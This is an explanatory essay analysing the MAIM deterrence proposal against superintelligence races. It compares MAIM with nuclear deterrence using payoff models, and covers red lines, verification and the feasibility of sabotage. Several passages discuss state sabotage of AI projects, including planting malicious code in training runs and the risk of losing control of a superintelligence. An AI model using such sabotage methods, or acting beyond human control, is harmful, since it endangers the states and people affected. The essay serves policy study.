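# The objection that MAIM deters a gain where nuclear deterrence deters an attack

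## What is the objection, and how does MAIM differ from nuclear deterrence?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for keeping rival states from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google), and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed it in the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state should expect its rivals to sabotage its AI project if it tries to gain a lead large enough to leave them at its mercy, which they call a "bid for dominance". States that expect sabotage may decide not to try.

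The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear condition in which any first strike would bring devastating retaliation. Much of the criticism of MAIM starts from the point that nuclear deterrence stops a state from launching an attack, while MAIM would have to stop a state from acquiring something it badly wants. Critics infer that states would be less inclined to hold back under MAIM, and that rivals would have more trouble making their threats believable.

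### The proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that a rival's superintelligence project threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival can control what it builds. If the rival keeps control, it can develop new weapons faster than other states can counter them, and it may find a way around their nuclear deterrents. If it loses control, the AI endangers everybody. Promises of peaceful use do not help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a later defence of the paper, Hendrycks and Khoja remark that such promises from the United States would not reassure Russia.

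The danger comes more from the gap between rivals than from any absolute level of capability. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that no capability threshold would automatically give supremacy to a rival that reached it a week early. But a small gap could widen fast through an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which many AIs design the next generation. This recursion is the MAIM proposal's main example of a red line, the act that a deterring state says will trigger its response.

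The response is a "maiming attack", the paper's term for any attack on a rival's AI project. Maiming attacks form an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage to overt cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on datacenters, and then to broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis sees two uses for such a ladder. It gives the rival a chance to back down at each step, and it lets the attacker find out what milder measures achieve before trying harsher ones.

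The case for MAIM is partly a forecast. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed that set out MAIM for a general audience, predicts that "it will become the default regime". The reasoning is that states already have the motive and the means. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence services and cyber commands need little excuse to prepare operations against a rival's technology, and that the datacenters are too large and too hot to hide easily underground. Beyond this default, the recommendations are that states agree on escalation ladders, discuss red lines, develop verification, and avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would read as a drastic escalation.

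Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that they could not tell whether *Superintelligence Strategy* was describing how the world will work or how it should. Delaney later concluded that it defended both claims. One weakness of the forecast is that it relies on states recognising their position. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is otherwise fairly open to deterrence, notes that the main players must already believe in MAIM for it to work. A government has no reason to threaten a rival's AI research unless the research alarms it, and the rival has no reason to hold back unless it believes the government is alarmed.

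### Nuclear deterrence and its vocabulary

MAD depends on a secure second strike. A state striking first would try to destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be used, but if enough of them survive, on submarines or mobile launchers for instance, the enemy can still devastate the attacker. Once both sides have such forces, neither can profit from striking first. The political scientist James Fearon, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, expects this to remain true even with very advanced AI, because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike in real conditions and the defender has cheap countermeasures such as decoys and random movement. Karl Mueller of RAND adds, in the same volume, that mutual vulnerability results far more from the physics of missile defence than from any state's willingness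 to be vulnerable.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invasion would stall. Punishment threatens enough harm in response that even a successful aggressor would end up worse off. MAD relies almost entirely on punishment, because neither side can stop the other's missiles but each can retaliate with ruinous force. The lower rungs of the MAIM ladder are mostly denial, since sabotage aims to make the project fail. Only the top rung, attacks on non-AI targets, is clearly punishment.

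Both kinds of deterrence aim to keep a rival from starting something. Compellence uses threats to make a rival stop or undo what it is already doing, and strategists generally regard it as harder because the rival has to give way in public. On paper, MAIM is deterrence so long as the red line is a recursion that the rival has not begun. In practice, the two are hard to separate, because companies train frontier models all the time, and demanding that a state halt a programme already under way, or open it to inspectors, is compellence.

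The last two terms, preventive and preemptive, describe attacks made before the other side has struck. For Mueller, a preventive attack weakens an adversary ahead of a possible conflict, or removes a threat altogether, by armed force or related means such as cyberattack. A preemptive attack is made because the attacker thinks the other side is about to strike. Mueller says the two have much in common, but that preemptive war may be legal while merely preventive war usually is not. The defenders of MAIM use both words. *Superintelligence Strategy* refers to "preventive sabotage", and Hendrycks and Khoja refer to "AI preemption". "Preemption" helps their case more, but it is accurate only if an unfinished AI project already counts as an imminent attack. That view is close to their claim that a bid for dominance can be an act of war.

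### Four points of difference

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act deterred | Launching a nuclear attack | Making a bid for dominance, for example by starting an intelligence recursion |
| What a complying state gives up | The attack; it keeps its arsenal | The capability itself, with the power or safety it might have brought |
| Timing of the threatened strike | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
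| Who strikes first | The state that breaks the rule | The state that enforces the rule |

Under MAD, a state can own thousands of warheads and refine them for decades without provoking retaliation. In a footnote, Wildeford and Delaney make an exception for countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as nuclear powers, for which building the weapon is itself the red line. MAIM is therefore more like the effort to keep new states from getting the bomb than the standoff between states that have it.

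A launch is also a discrete event, while AI progress is gradual. A state can move toward a forbidden capability in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the difficulty of observing the threshold among the first limits of the nuclear analogy.

States also give up more by complying with MAIM than with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power that refrains from attacking its rival keeps its weapons, territory and economy, whereas a state that refrains from building superintelligence forgoes the thing it was after and must also trust that its rival is refraining. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes outcomes ranging from permanent dominance to subjugation, and MIRI's essay argues that these stakes give states an extraordinarily strong motive to press on. The paper would answer that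 the same stakes give rivals an equally strong motive to stop them.

Under MAIM, a government that sabotages a rival's AI project acts on an estimate of what the project will become, whereas retaliation under MAD responds to something that has already happened. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and infer a sprint for superintelligence, when the chips are for a nationwide cloud service. Sabotage would then start a conflict over a threat that didn't exist. Analysts could also make the opposite error and miss a new model architecture that needs no unusual stock of hardware, which would let the rival win.

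The last row of the table probably matters most for credibility, the target's belief that the threatening state is able and willing to act. A state can uphold MAD for generations without starting hostilities, but to uphold MAIM against a rival that ignores its threat, it must start them and risk retaliation.

### The objection step by step

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. MAD forbids the launch of an attack, while MAIM forbids the acquisition of a capability.
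2. A state that refrains from a nuclear attack gives up little that it wants, because the attack would bring its own destruction. A state that refrains from building superintelligence gives up a gain that may be immense.
3. Nuclear retaliation is catastrophic and very likely to get through. A maiming attack may fail, or may only delay the project.
4. Under MAD a state carries out its threat after its rival has attacked. Under MAIM it must strike first, at a rival that has attacked no one, on the strength of an uncertain forecast.
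5. By striking first, the enforcing state exposes itself to retaliation that it could have avoided by doing nothing.

Conclusion A: restraint comes less naturally under MAIM than under MAD, because the state gives up more and has less to fear.

The objection concludes that threats are less credible under MAIM than under MAD, because a state that carries out a MAIM threat starts a conflict on doubtful evidence and takes a risk it could have avoided.

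Either conclusion can hold without the other. A state might believe a rival's threat and still think superintelligence worth the risk. Or it might be willing to stop if it believed the threat, but not believe it. Delaney's later restatement of MAIM, in which China threatens an American project, has one premise that China will carry out maiming attacks and another that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

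Conclusion B does not mean that nuclear threats are easy to believe. Once the missiles have landed, retaliation saves no one, and Cold War strategists worried a great deal about whether a leader would carry it out. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the destructiveness of the weapons makes up for this doubt, since even a small chance of catastrophic loss weighs heavily. He writes that limited punishments lack this advantage and so need to be more credible. The lower rungs of the MAIM ladder are limited punishments of this kind.

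Several critics developed the objection in parts over roughly a year, and the defence appeared midway through. *Superintelligence Strategy* came out in March 2025, and Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded for RAND on 13 March with *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They doubted the threat and observed that halting an AI programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. That observation is the core of the case that restraint is unnatural. Wildeford and Delaney built on the RAND commentary by listing seven features that make MAD work and that MAIM lacks or may lack, including clear red lines and retaliation that reliably succeeds. On 11 April Abecassis compared the size of the gain with the strength of the threat, and on 14 August Arnold wrote about how hard it would be for states to observe one another.

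Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, replied to all of them on 22 September. Schmidt and Wang did not sign the reply, so its concessions and new arguments are Hendrycks and Khoja's alone. Michael Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary with two others, made the sharpest criticism of the nuclear comparison after the reply, in early 2026.

### The quarrel over the analogy

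In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He attributes the nuclear peace to the fact that neither side could successfully strike first. Each kept a force that would survive an attack, and neither had to live under a constant threat of preemption. MAIM relies for enforcement on the first strike, which MAD had made pointless. Mazarr admits that both superpowers experimented with first-strike weapons and warfighting doctrines, but he thinks their leaders always understood that using them on a large scale would be futile.

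The objection is correct about what each regime must leave vulnerable. MAD requires that weapons survive while societies remain vulnerable, whereas MAIM requires that the AI projects themselves remain vulnerable, because no one can deter a project that is safe from sabotage. Mazarr would instead disperse and harden AI infrastructure, and he regards that resilience as the real counterpart of a second strike.

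*Superintelligence Strategy* draws its parallel with an earlier period of nuclear history, when it says bids for a nuclear monopoly also risked preemption. The TIME op-ed says the destabilising pursuit of monopoly "eventually gave way to the stability of MAD". The parallel is partly right, since a state nearing a monopoly in either nuclear weapons or AI gives its rivals a reason to act early. But the American monopoly ended in 1949 because the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, and the stability that followed depended on both sides having the weapon. Under MAIM, neither side is supposed to get superintelligence. The early nuclear years therefore support the claim that a bid for monopoly is dangerous, but give much less support to the claim that threats of sabotage will produce a stable peace.

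By September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja were putting little weight on the comparison with MAD, calling it a "pedagogical parallel" and resting the case for MAIM on the particular features of AI. They agree that MAD works by retaliation and MAIM by preemption, and they liken MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They also set a lower bar for MAIM than the decades over which MAD has helped prevent nuclear war. MAIM has to hold off destabilising projects only for some years, until states can move to a regime they can verify.

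This answers part of the criticism. Wildeford and Delaney had asked whether a state could attribute an attack and whether its ability to retaliate would survive one. A state that sabotages a project out of fear needs neither capability. The lower standard also matters, because a regime could be much weaker than MAD and still last long enough to be useful.

However, if MAIM's defenders give up the analogy and say it works by a different mechanism, they cannot cite eight decades without nuclear war as evidence that it will work. They would no longer have to show that restraint is as natural as under MAD, but they would still have to explain why a state would give up an immense gain because someone might sabotage it, and why anyone would believe that a rival will strike first. Abecassis's test in the MIRI essay sets much the same requirements without assuming anything about nuclear weapons: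 the deterring state must be able and willing to act, and the harm it threatens must outweigh what the other side stands to gain. His example is the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

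## Is building superintelligence a gain, an attack, or both?

In Abecassis's Taiwan example, the United States hopes to deter an invasion, which is clearly an attack. Training an AI system does not look like an attack. A government might want superintelligence to cure diseases, enrich its citizens, or stop somebody else from getting it first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr described threats to sabotage AI development, rather than the development itself, as "unilateral and coercive".

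Hendrycks and Khoja quote that phrase and reply that the state pursuing total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, while a rival that threatens sabotage is only trying to keep some balance of power. They say that states could consider a bid for such dominance an act of war, and that sabotage is a proportionate response because a state with complete power might escape the nuclear deterrent that restrains it today.

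Their reply runs together three claims that could be true or false separately:

- Superintelligence in one state's hands would gravely harm or endanger the others.
- The others could not trust its owner to hold back.
- Pursuing it is already aggression, before anyone has used it.

A government deciding whether to sabotage a project needs to believe only that the project endangers its country and that it cannot rely on the builder's goodwill. It does not have to consider the project an act of war. Whether the project counts as aggression matters when the government has to justify the sabotage to allies and voters. If the government fears loss of control, it does not even need to distrust the builder. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a recursion would alarm a state's own allies, who might trust its intentions completely and still want it to stop.

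The threat to others does not reduce what the builder gives up by holding back. A superintelligence project can be a gain for its builder and a threat to everyone else, just as a dam can bring one country electricity and leave the country downstream without water. A real threat gives rivals a stronger motive for sabotage, which makes their warnings easier to believe, but it does much less to show that the builder would readily hold back.

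The builder may also see itself as the defender. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis expects states to pursue superintelligence hardest if they fear a rival will get there first or see no other route to lasting security. The state building superintelligence and the state sabotaging it could then both claim self-defence.

### Would superintelligence bring dominance?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the leading state would pull far enough ahead to dominate. Writing in 2025, they put China about six months behind the United States and saw little sign of a sudden jump. They thought China could very likely steal an American model by copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. They also expected a state behind in AI to be able to protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate.

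Delaney later added that an attacker with an early superintelligence might send miniature drones to jam an enemy's missile launchers, but would probably miss some, and dozens of warheads might survive. Delaney also suggested that theft is a less dependable equaliser, because China has less computing power and might fall behind even if it stole the same models.

A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article agrees that there would be less reason for sabotage if everyone could be confident that the gap would stay small throughout, but argues that a recursion could widen it. The commenter also says that stealing weights is arguably a maiming attack, since it narrows the gap, and that a world in which China keeps up by stealing models is therefore already a mild version of MAIM.

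Even a short lead might matter. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has discussed doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even in a month. At the slower rate, a state that began its recursion six months before its rival would be five years of ordinary research ahead when the rival began. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that no government can base its security on the hope that those companies are wrong.

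But a state could not immediately turn five years of research into equivalent military power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. He argues that biology and strategic decision-making are too complex and too subject to chance for more intelligence to produce proportionate results. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories would still have to make things, so many advantages would take years to materialise. He also expects progress to require several technical approaches, which would make it even more uneven. If he is right, no single moment would give one state the chance to impose its will on the rest.

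Mazarr's argument is more persuasive for drones and missile defences than for cyberweapons, which need no factory. Abecassis worries about a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. Delaney thinks states could guard against this by disconnecting their nuclear command systems from outside networks. Doing so would close the fastest route to dominance, and the slower routes would leave rivals time to respond.

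How much the winner would gain is also in doubt. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that winning the AI race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit unless the winner has a plan for turning capability into advantage. If superintelligence would not bring dominance, rivals have less to fear from it and the builder has less to lose by holding back, which weakens the case for calling the project either an attack or a gain.

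Deterrence, though, depends more on what governments believe than on what is true. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that a side which thinks it is losing, rightly or wrongly, may respond in extreme ways. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that whoever comes first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Mazarr concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, but argues that as of early 2026 neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to expect a sudden reversal. American officials assumed that they were ahead and would stay there, and most reports indicated that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual.

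Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He is unsure partly because more of the influential people in China seem sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they stay sceptical and turn out to be wrong, the United States could make a real bid for dominance without facing any threat of sabotage.

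### Could the leader promise not to use it?

A project that rivals could trust would look much less like an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja rule out such trust. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), AI governance researchers Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a leading state could deliberately earn it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so.

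Patell and Guest find the problem very hard if everyone is certain that the United States alone will get that power. The promise has to bind a future government that is far stronger than the one making it, and penalties that look severe today may look trivial by then. They call this the power shift problem. Intentions also change, which they call the type shift problem. New leaders take office, and existing ones may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

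Expensive gestures of goodwill do not make a government's promise not to exploit its advantage more credible. Suppose that exploiting the advantage would be worth *G* to an aggressive government, and that the government spends *S* now on a gesture. Later it will end up with *G* − *S* if it exploits the advantage and −*S* if it does not. The difference is still *G*, so the gesture does not affect its choice. An aggressive government also has more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding war until it is dominant, so it will be just as willing to spend *S*, and other governments cannot tell from the gesture which kind of government is making it. A penalty for breaking the promise would help, but only if it were larger than *G*.

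One penalty for breaking a public promise is damage to a state's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, and a dominant United States might care less about what other countries thought. Patell and Guest see more potential in holding assets hostage. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But the chips might be worth little compared with what the United States would gain by breaking it, and if it were powerful enough, it might take them back by force.

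A more radical idea is to build AI systems that would refuse to help overthrow or subjugate other countries. Developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably. Adversaries would also have to be convinced that the United States had no secret system without the safeguard, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. And a system that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people turned into weapons.

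Reassurance is more likely to work when adversaries are unsure of the danger. Patell and Guest list three things a government might doubt: that AI can bring dominance at all, that the United States is on course to achieve it, and that the United States would use that dominance against them. If a government gave each of these even odds, conditional on the one before, it would put the danger at one in eight. Halving its estimate of American hostility would lower that to one in sixteen, which might be enough to keep it from starting a war. The reassurance might also need to last only until the rival caught up.

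Partial reassurance is sufficient only because of uncertainty, however, and a successful recursion would remove much of that uncertainty. A promise would therefore be least convincing when rivals were most tempted to act. Signals can also be misread well before that point. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

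Hendrycks and Khoja therefore generalize too much about distrust, but they are close to right about the situation that worries them most. Even a completely believable promise would cover only the builder's deliberate actions, so it would not reassure anyone who feared that the builder would lose control.

### Could anyone tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI?

Even if rivals are right to fear a bid for dominance, they have to be able to recognise one. The proposed red line, an intelligence recursion, is meant to make that possible, and it does not cover the AI-assisted research that companies already do. If states could enforce that line and nothing broader, the objection would be much weaker, because a state that complied would keep its chatbots, medical research and automated factories and give up only one way of making AI progress.

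Abecassis doubts that states can separate the two so neatly. He expects AI to speed up AI research smoothly, which invites salami slicing, where a state advances in steps too small to provoke a response. He also worries about the "breakout" distance, the gap between permitted work and a decisive advantage. A state could use AI for autonomous software development, which is allowed, and then use the same systems to build a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal, leaving rivals very little time to notice and react.

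Drawing the line earlier, at the ability to automate research, raises different problems. As the MIRI essay explains, a model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if no one intended it. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they often improve a model considerably after training it, for example by giving it better tools. A foreign government would have to assess these abilities from the outside.

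The two sides also disagree about how fast a recursion would move. Abecassis raises the possibility that it would move too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Delaney argues that the red line is useful only if a recursion is slow enough for China to detect but fast enough that it could give the United States a decisive lead. Delaney thinks China would probably have time to notice and respond to a recursion that took months to years.

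Inspections would make detection easier, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would be threatening to punish a violation it could not detect without the inspections it was demanding. To avoid this, he says, the state would have to threaten something other than the suspect project, such as harmless AI services or assets unrelated to AI. Other states would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

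Until inspectors are allowed in, governments must rely on spying. Arnold, in AI Frontiers, thinks they would watch the wrong things. Computing power, chips and datacenters are relatively easy to count, but new algorithms and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American policymakers and many leading developers in January 2025 because it needed far less money and hardware than its American counterparts. Spying can also make matters worse, because a rival cannot easily tell whether an agent inside its laboratory is checking for a recursion or stealing the means to carry one out.

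Arnold fears that such uncertainty could reinforce itself. If a government expects its rival to sabotage it for seeming close to superintelligence, it has a reason to strike first. The rival can reason the same way, so both might prepare to attack even though neither had begun a recursion.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would create the same danger even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM causes the problem, but it does not make a bid for dominance any easier to recognise.

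They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out where that threshold lies. The law constrains people even though it relies on vague words such as "reasonable". Delaney gives the similar example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down, but the risk makes it more cautious.

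These examples show that a state can be vague about how much it will tolerate. But the acts in them, such as a blackout or an aircraft over the border, are fairly easy to see, and the uncertainty is about the response. By contrast, a rival may not know whether a recursion has happened. A government that wrongly suspects a recursion could punish an innocent state, and a state that expects punishment either way has less reason to comply.

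Hendrycks and Khoja see ambiguous red lines as a starting point, which states would clarify through continuing talks. If the talks failed, small acts of sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far. In time, states could move to verification by checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect datacenters. This partly answers Abecassis, because states could begin with espionage and mild sabotage before they had any inspections. But the early steps would depend on the kind of intelligence that Arnold distrusts.

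It is uncertain how soon verification could take over. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that states can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and independently audit. Patell and Guest are more cautious. They describe the technology for checking what an AI system can do as relatively new. They also stress that inspectors must rule out systems they have never heard of. A hidden recursion would be one such system.

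Hendrycks and Khoja also propose a behavioural test. They say that if a state hardens its AI project against attack and ignores demands for transparency, its rivals will have ample confirmation that its intentions are belligerent. But Mazarr recommends hardening to discourage a first strike, so a state that only fears sabotage could harden its project in the same way as a state bidding for dominance.

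Abecassis proposes moving the red line much further back, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacenters. Rivals can see a chip factory or a datacenter far more easily than they can see what an AI is doing, and they would have more time to respond. He accepts that this would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI. The narrow line around recursion spares those benefits but is hard to police. Under his proposal, even a state with no wish to dominate anyone would have to give up part of what it wanted from AI.

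## Why would a state give up a gain because it might be sabotaged?

Wherever the red line is, a state must decide whether to comply or to go ahead and risk sabotage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubted in their RAND commentary that complying would be better, because halting an AI programme has "essentially the same costs" as having a rival sabotage it. If they are right, the state may as well continue, since the sabotage might fail.

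### The arithmetic of an attempt

Suppose a state is considering a bid for dominance. Let *p* be the chance that its rivals' sabotage succeeds, *G* the value of the prize, and *L* the value of the programme that successful sabotage would destroy. Let *K* be any further punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. On average, the attempt is worth

(1 − *p*)*G* − *p*(*L* + *K*).

Restraint is worth *R*, and the threat works only if *R* is the larger of the two. The RAND claim amounts to saying that *R* = −*L*. If the rivals threaten sabotage and nothing more, *K* is 0, and the attempt beats restraint by

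(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* + *L* = (1 − *p*)(*G* + *L*).

Trying has a higher expected payoff than halting whenever *p*, the chance that sabotage succeeds, is below 1. More reliable sabotage shrinks this advantage but doesn't remove it, so denial alone cannot deter. Even a very cautious government would make the same decision as a bold one, because if the sabotage succeeds, it is no worse off than if it had halted, and if the sabotage fails, it gets the gain.

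The numbers below are invented and only show how the terms interact. In every row the prize is worth 100, the programme is worth 5, and sabotage has a 90% chance of success.

| Situation | Punishment *K* | Restraint *R* | Attempt | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage only | 0 | −5 | 5.5 | No |
| Sabotage with added punishment | 12 | −5 | −5.3 | Yes, narrowly |
| Sabotage only, but a complying state keeps useful AI | 0 | 6 | 5.5 | Yes, narrowly |
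| Added punishment, but the state expects its rival to race | 12 | −50 | −5.3 | No |

In the first row, the state goes ahead even though it will probably fail. Either a punishment of 12 or permitted AI worth 6 would alone change its decision. In the last row, holding back means letting a rival win, so the punishment would have to exceed about 62 to deter the state. The punishment needed also grows quickly as sabotage becomes less reliable. If halting sets the state back as much as sabotage does, a punishment of about 12 is enough when sabotage works 90% of the time, but it must exceed 105 when sabotage works half the time.

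A nuclear first strike is a far worse gamble. Suppose the attacker would gain 20 from the strike but lose 1,000 if the other side retaliated, and retaliation has a 95% chance of getting through. The strike's expected value is then 0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 1,000 = −949, compared with 0 for not attacking. Even a 2% chance of retaliation would make the expected value negative. Under MAIM, the gain may be larger than the loss from sabotage, in which case a small chance of escaping sabotage is enough to justify the attempt.

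The RAND comparison probably overstates what a state loses by halting. A state that stops short of a recursion keeps its datacenters, chips and researchers and can put them to permitted uses, whereas a missile strike would destroy some of them. A state that has not yet built much gives up even less. If a state loses nothing by holding back, so that *R* is 0, it becomes possible for sabotage alone to deter it, though the required chance of success is still high. In the example, that chance must exceed about 95%, or 80% if superintelligence would not bring dominance and the prize is worth only 20.

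### Could sabotage do enough damage?

In the MIRI essay, Abecassis argues that deterrence requires the threatened harm to outweigh the gain. He doubts that denial can meet this condition, because he expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it.

His reasons are mostly practical. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they might well notice interference, and they could go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. AI chips may be spread across many sites with different hardware and operators, and staff could cut the power before an attack reached all of them. It would also be hard to hit enough of the targets with missiles and drones.

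Abecassis also mentions two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a scenario in which unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes could halt AI development. He calls this a limited sample, and it is also weak evidence about real attacks because a game's outcome depends on what its designers and players assume about sabotage.

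Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are also doubtful in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They write that eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible and that it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Delaney gives reasons to think sabotage could do more. Computing power is currently very centralised, and a few nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere could damage enough electronics to set AI development back by years. China could also plant malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then finish its model but not trust it with military work, which would reduce *G*.

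Delay can also be a serious setback. The formula treats sabotage as either succeeding or failing, but a leading state could lose the whole gain to a six-month delay if its rival were five months behind. The delay would matter much less if the rival were years behind, or if the rival's project were set back just as badly, as tended to happen in the exercises.

If denial is too weak, MAIM's defenders must rely on *K*. Abecassis accepts that broader punishment could make the threat potent enough, but he considers it far more dangerous than denial because attacks on non-AI targets are harder to keep from escalating. He adds that states are often risk-averse, so a government nearly certain to lose a massive investment might hold back even if going ahead was better on average. By the reasoning above, however, caution helps only if halting would save part of that investment or if an attack would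 bring further punishment. Fear or ambition could also make leaders more willing to gamble than usual, and a government might let private companies press on for fear of spoiling its chance to win.

Delaney puts the chance that the United States would back down at about 60% if China feared disempowerment and had turned to maiming attacks. The American public does not treat global dominance as a priority and would very much want to avoid nuclear war. A settlement that left both countries as major powers could still meet most American objectives. In the formula, *K* is enormous and *R* is tolerable. Wildeford and Delaney had earlier identified the same step in the case for MAIM, that conceding some AI development would be better for the United States than war with China.

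Hawks might still prevail because submitting to a threat looks weak, but a president could present a slowdown as a response to America's own safety worries. Delaney combines the 60% with estimates for the earlier steps and arrives at about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more.

### What if the rival is racing anyway?

The last row of the table suggests that restraint depends heavily on what a state expects its rival to do. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the danger of AI will not itself restrain governments in a race, though many people hope it will because a catastrophe would hurt everyone.

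Tan's model has two states that can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs all human cognitive tasks, or wait. Deployment costs an investment *I*. With probability *π* the AI is safe and worth *V*, all of which goes to the state that deploys first. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The payoffs are:

- **State that deploys first:** *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
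- **State that waits:** −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying first is better than being second whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. But deployment has a positive expected value only if *πV* is greater than *I* + (1 − *π*)*D*. In another example with invented numbers, the investment is 10, the chance of safety is even and the catastrophe is 100. States then rush to deploy once AGI is worth more than 20, although the expected value is positive only above 120. If the catastrophe grows to 1,000, the first threshold stays at 20 and the second rises to 1,020. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

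A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike avoids the catastrophe, so a worse catastrophe makes it more reluctant to attack. In Tan's model of an AI race, however, waiting protects nobody, and a state that thinks its safety standards are better than its rival's has an extra reason to hurry. This reason gets stronger as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

The conclusion depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the loser of the race gets almost nothing, though Mazarr and others doubt that the winner would be that dominant. The second is that the rival is already racing, so a state cannot prevent the catastrophe by holding back.

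An earlier RAND model does not make the second assumption. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first country to develop AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries bear a shared loss *c*.

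When the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs *c*. If the gain is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. If the cost is larger, mutual restraint is stable, because neither country benefits from being the only one to accelerate. For example, if *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2, the gain is 24, so a shared cost of 10 does not prevent a race, but with a cost of 30 restraint can hold.

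The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the RAND model too, a country does better to accelerate if the other country accelerates, because the shared harm will then occur either way. Fear of catastrophe can therefore keep a race from starting, but does little to stop one that a state believes has already begun. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise finds that cumulative shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

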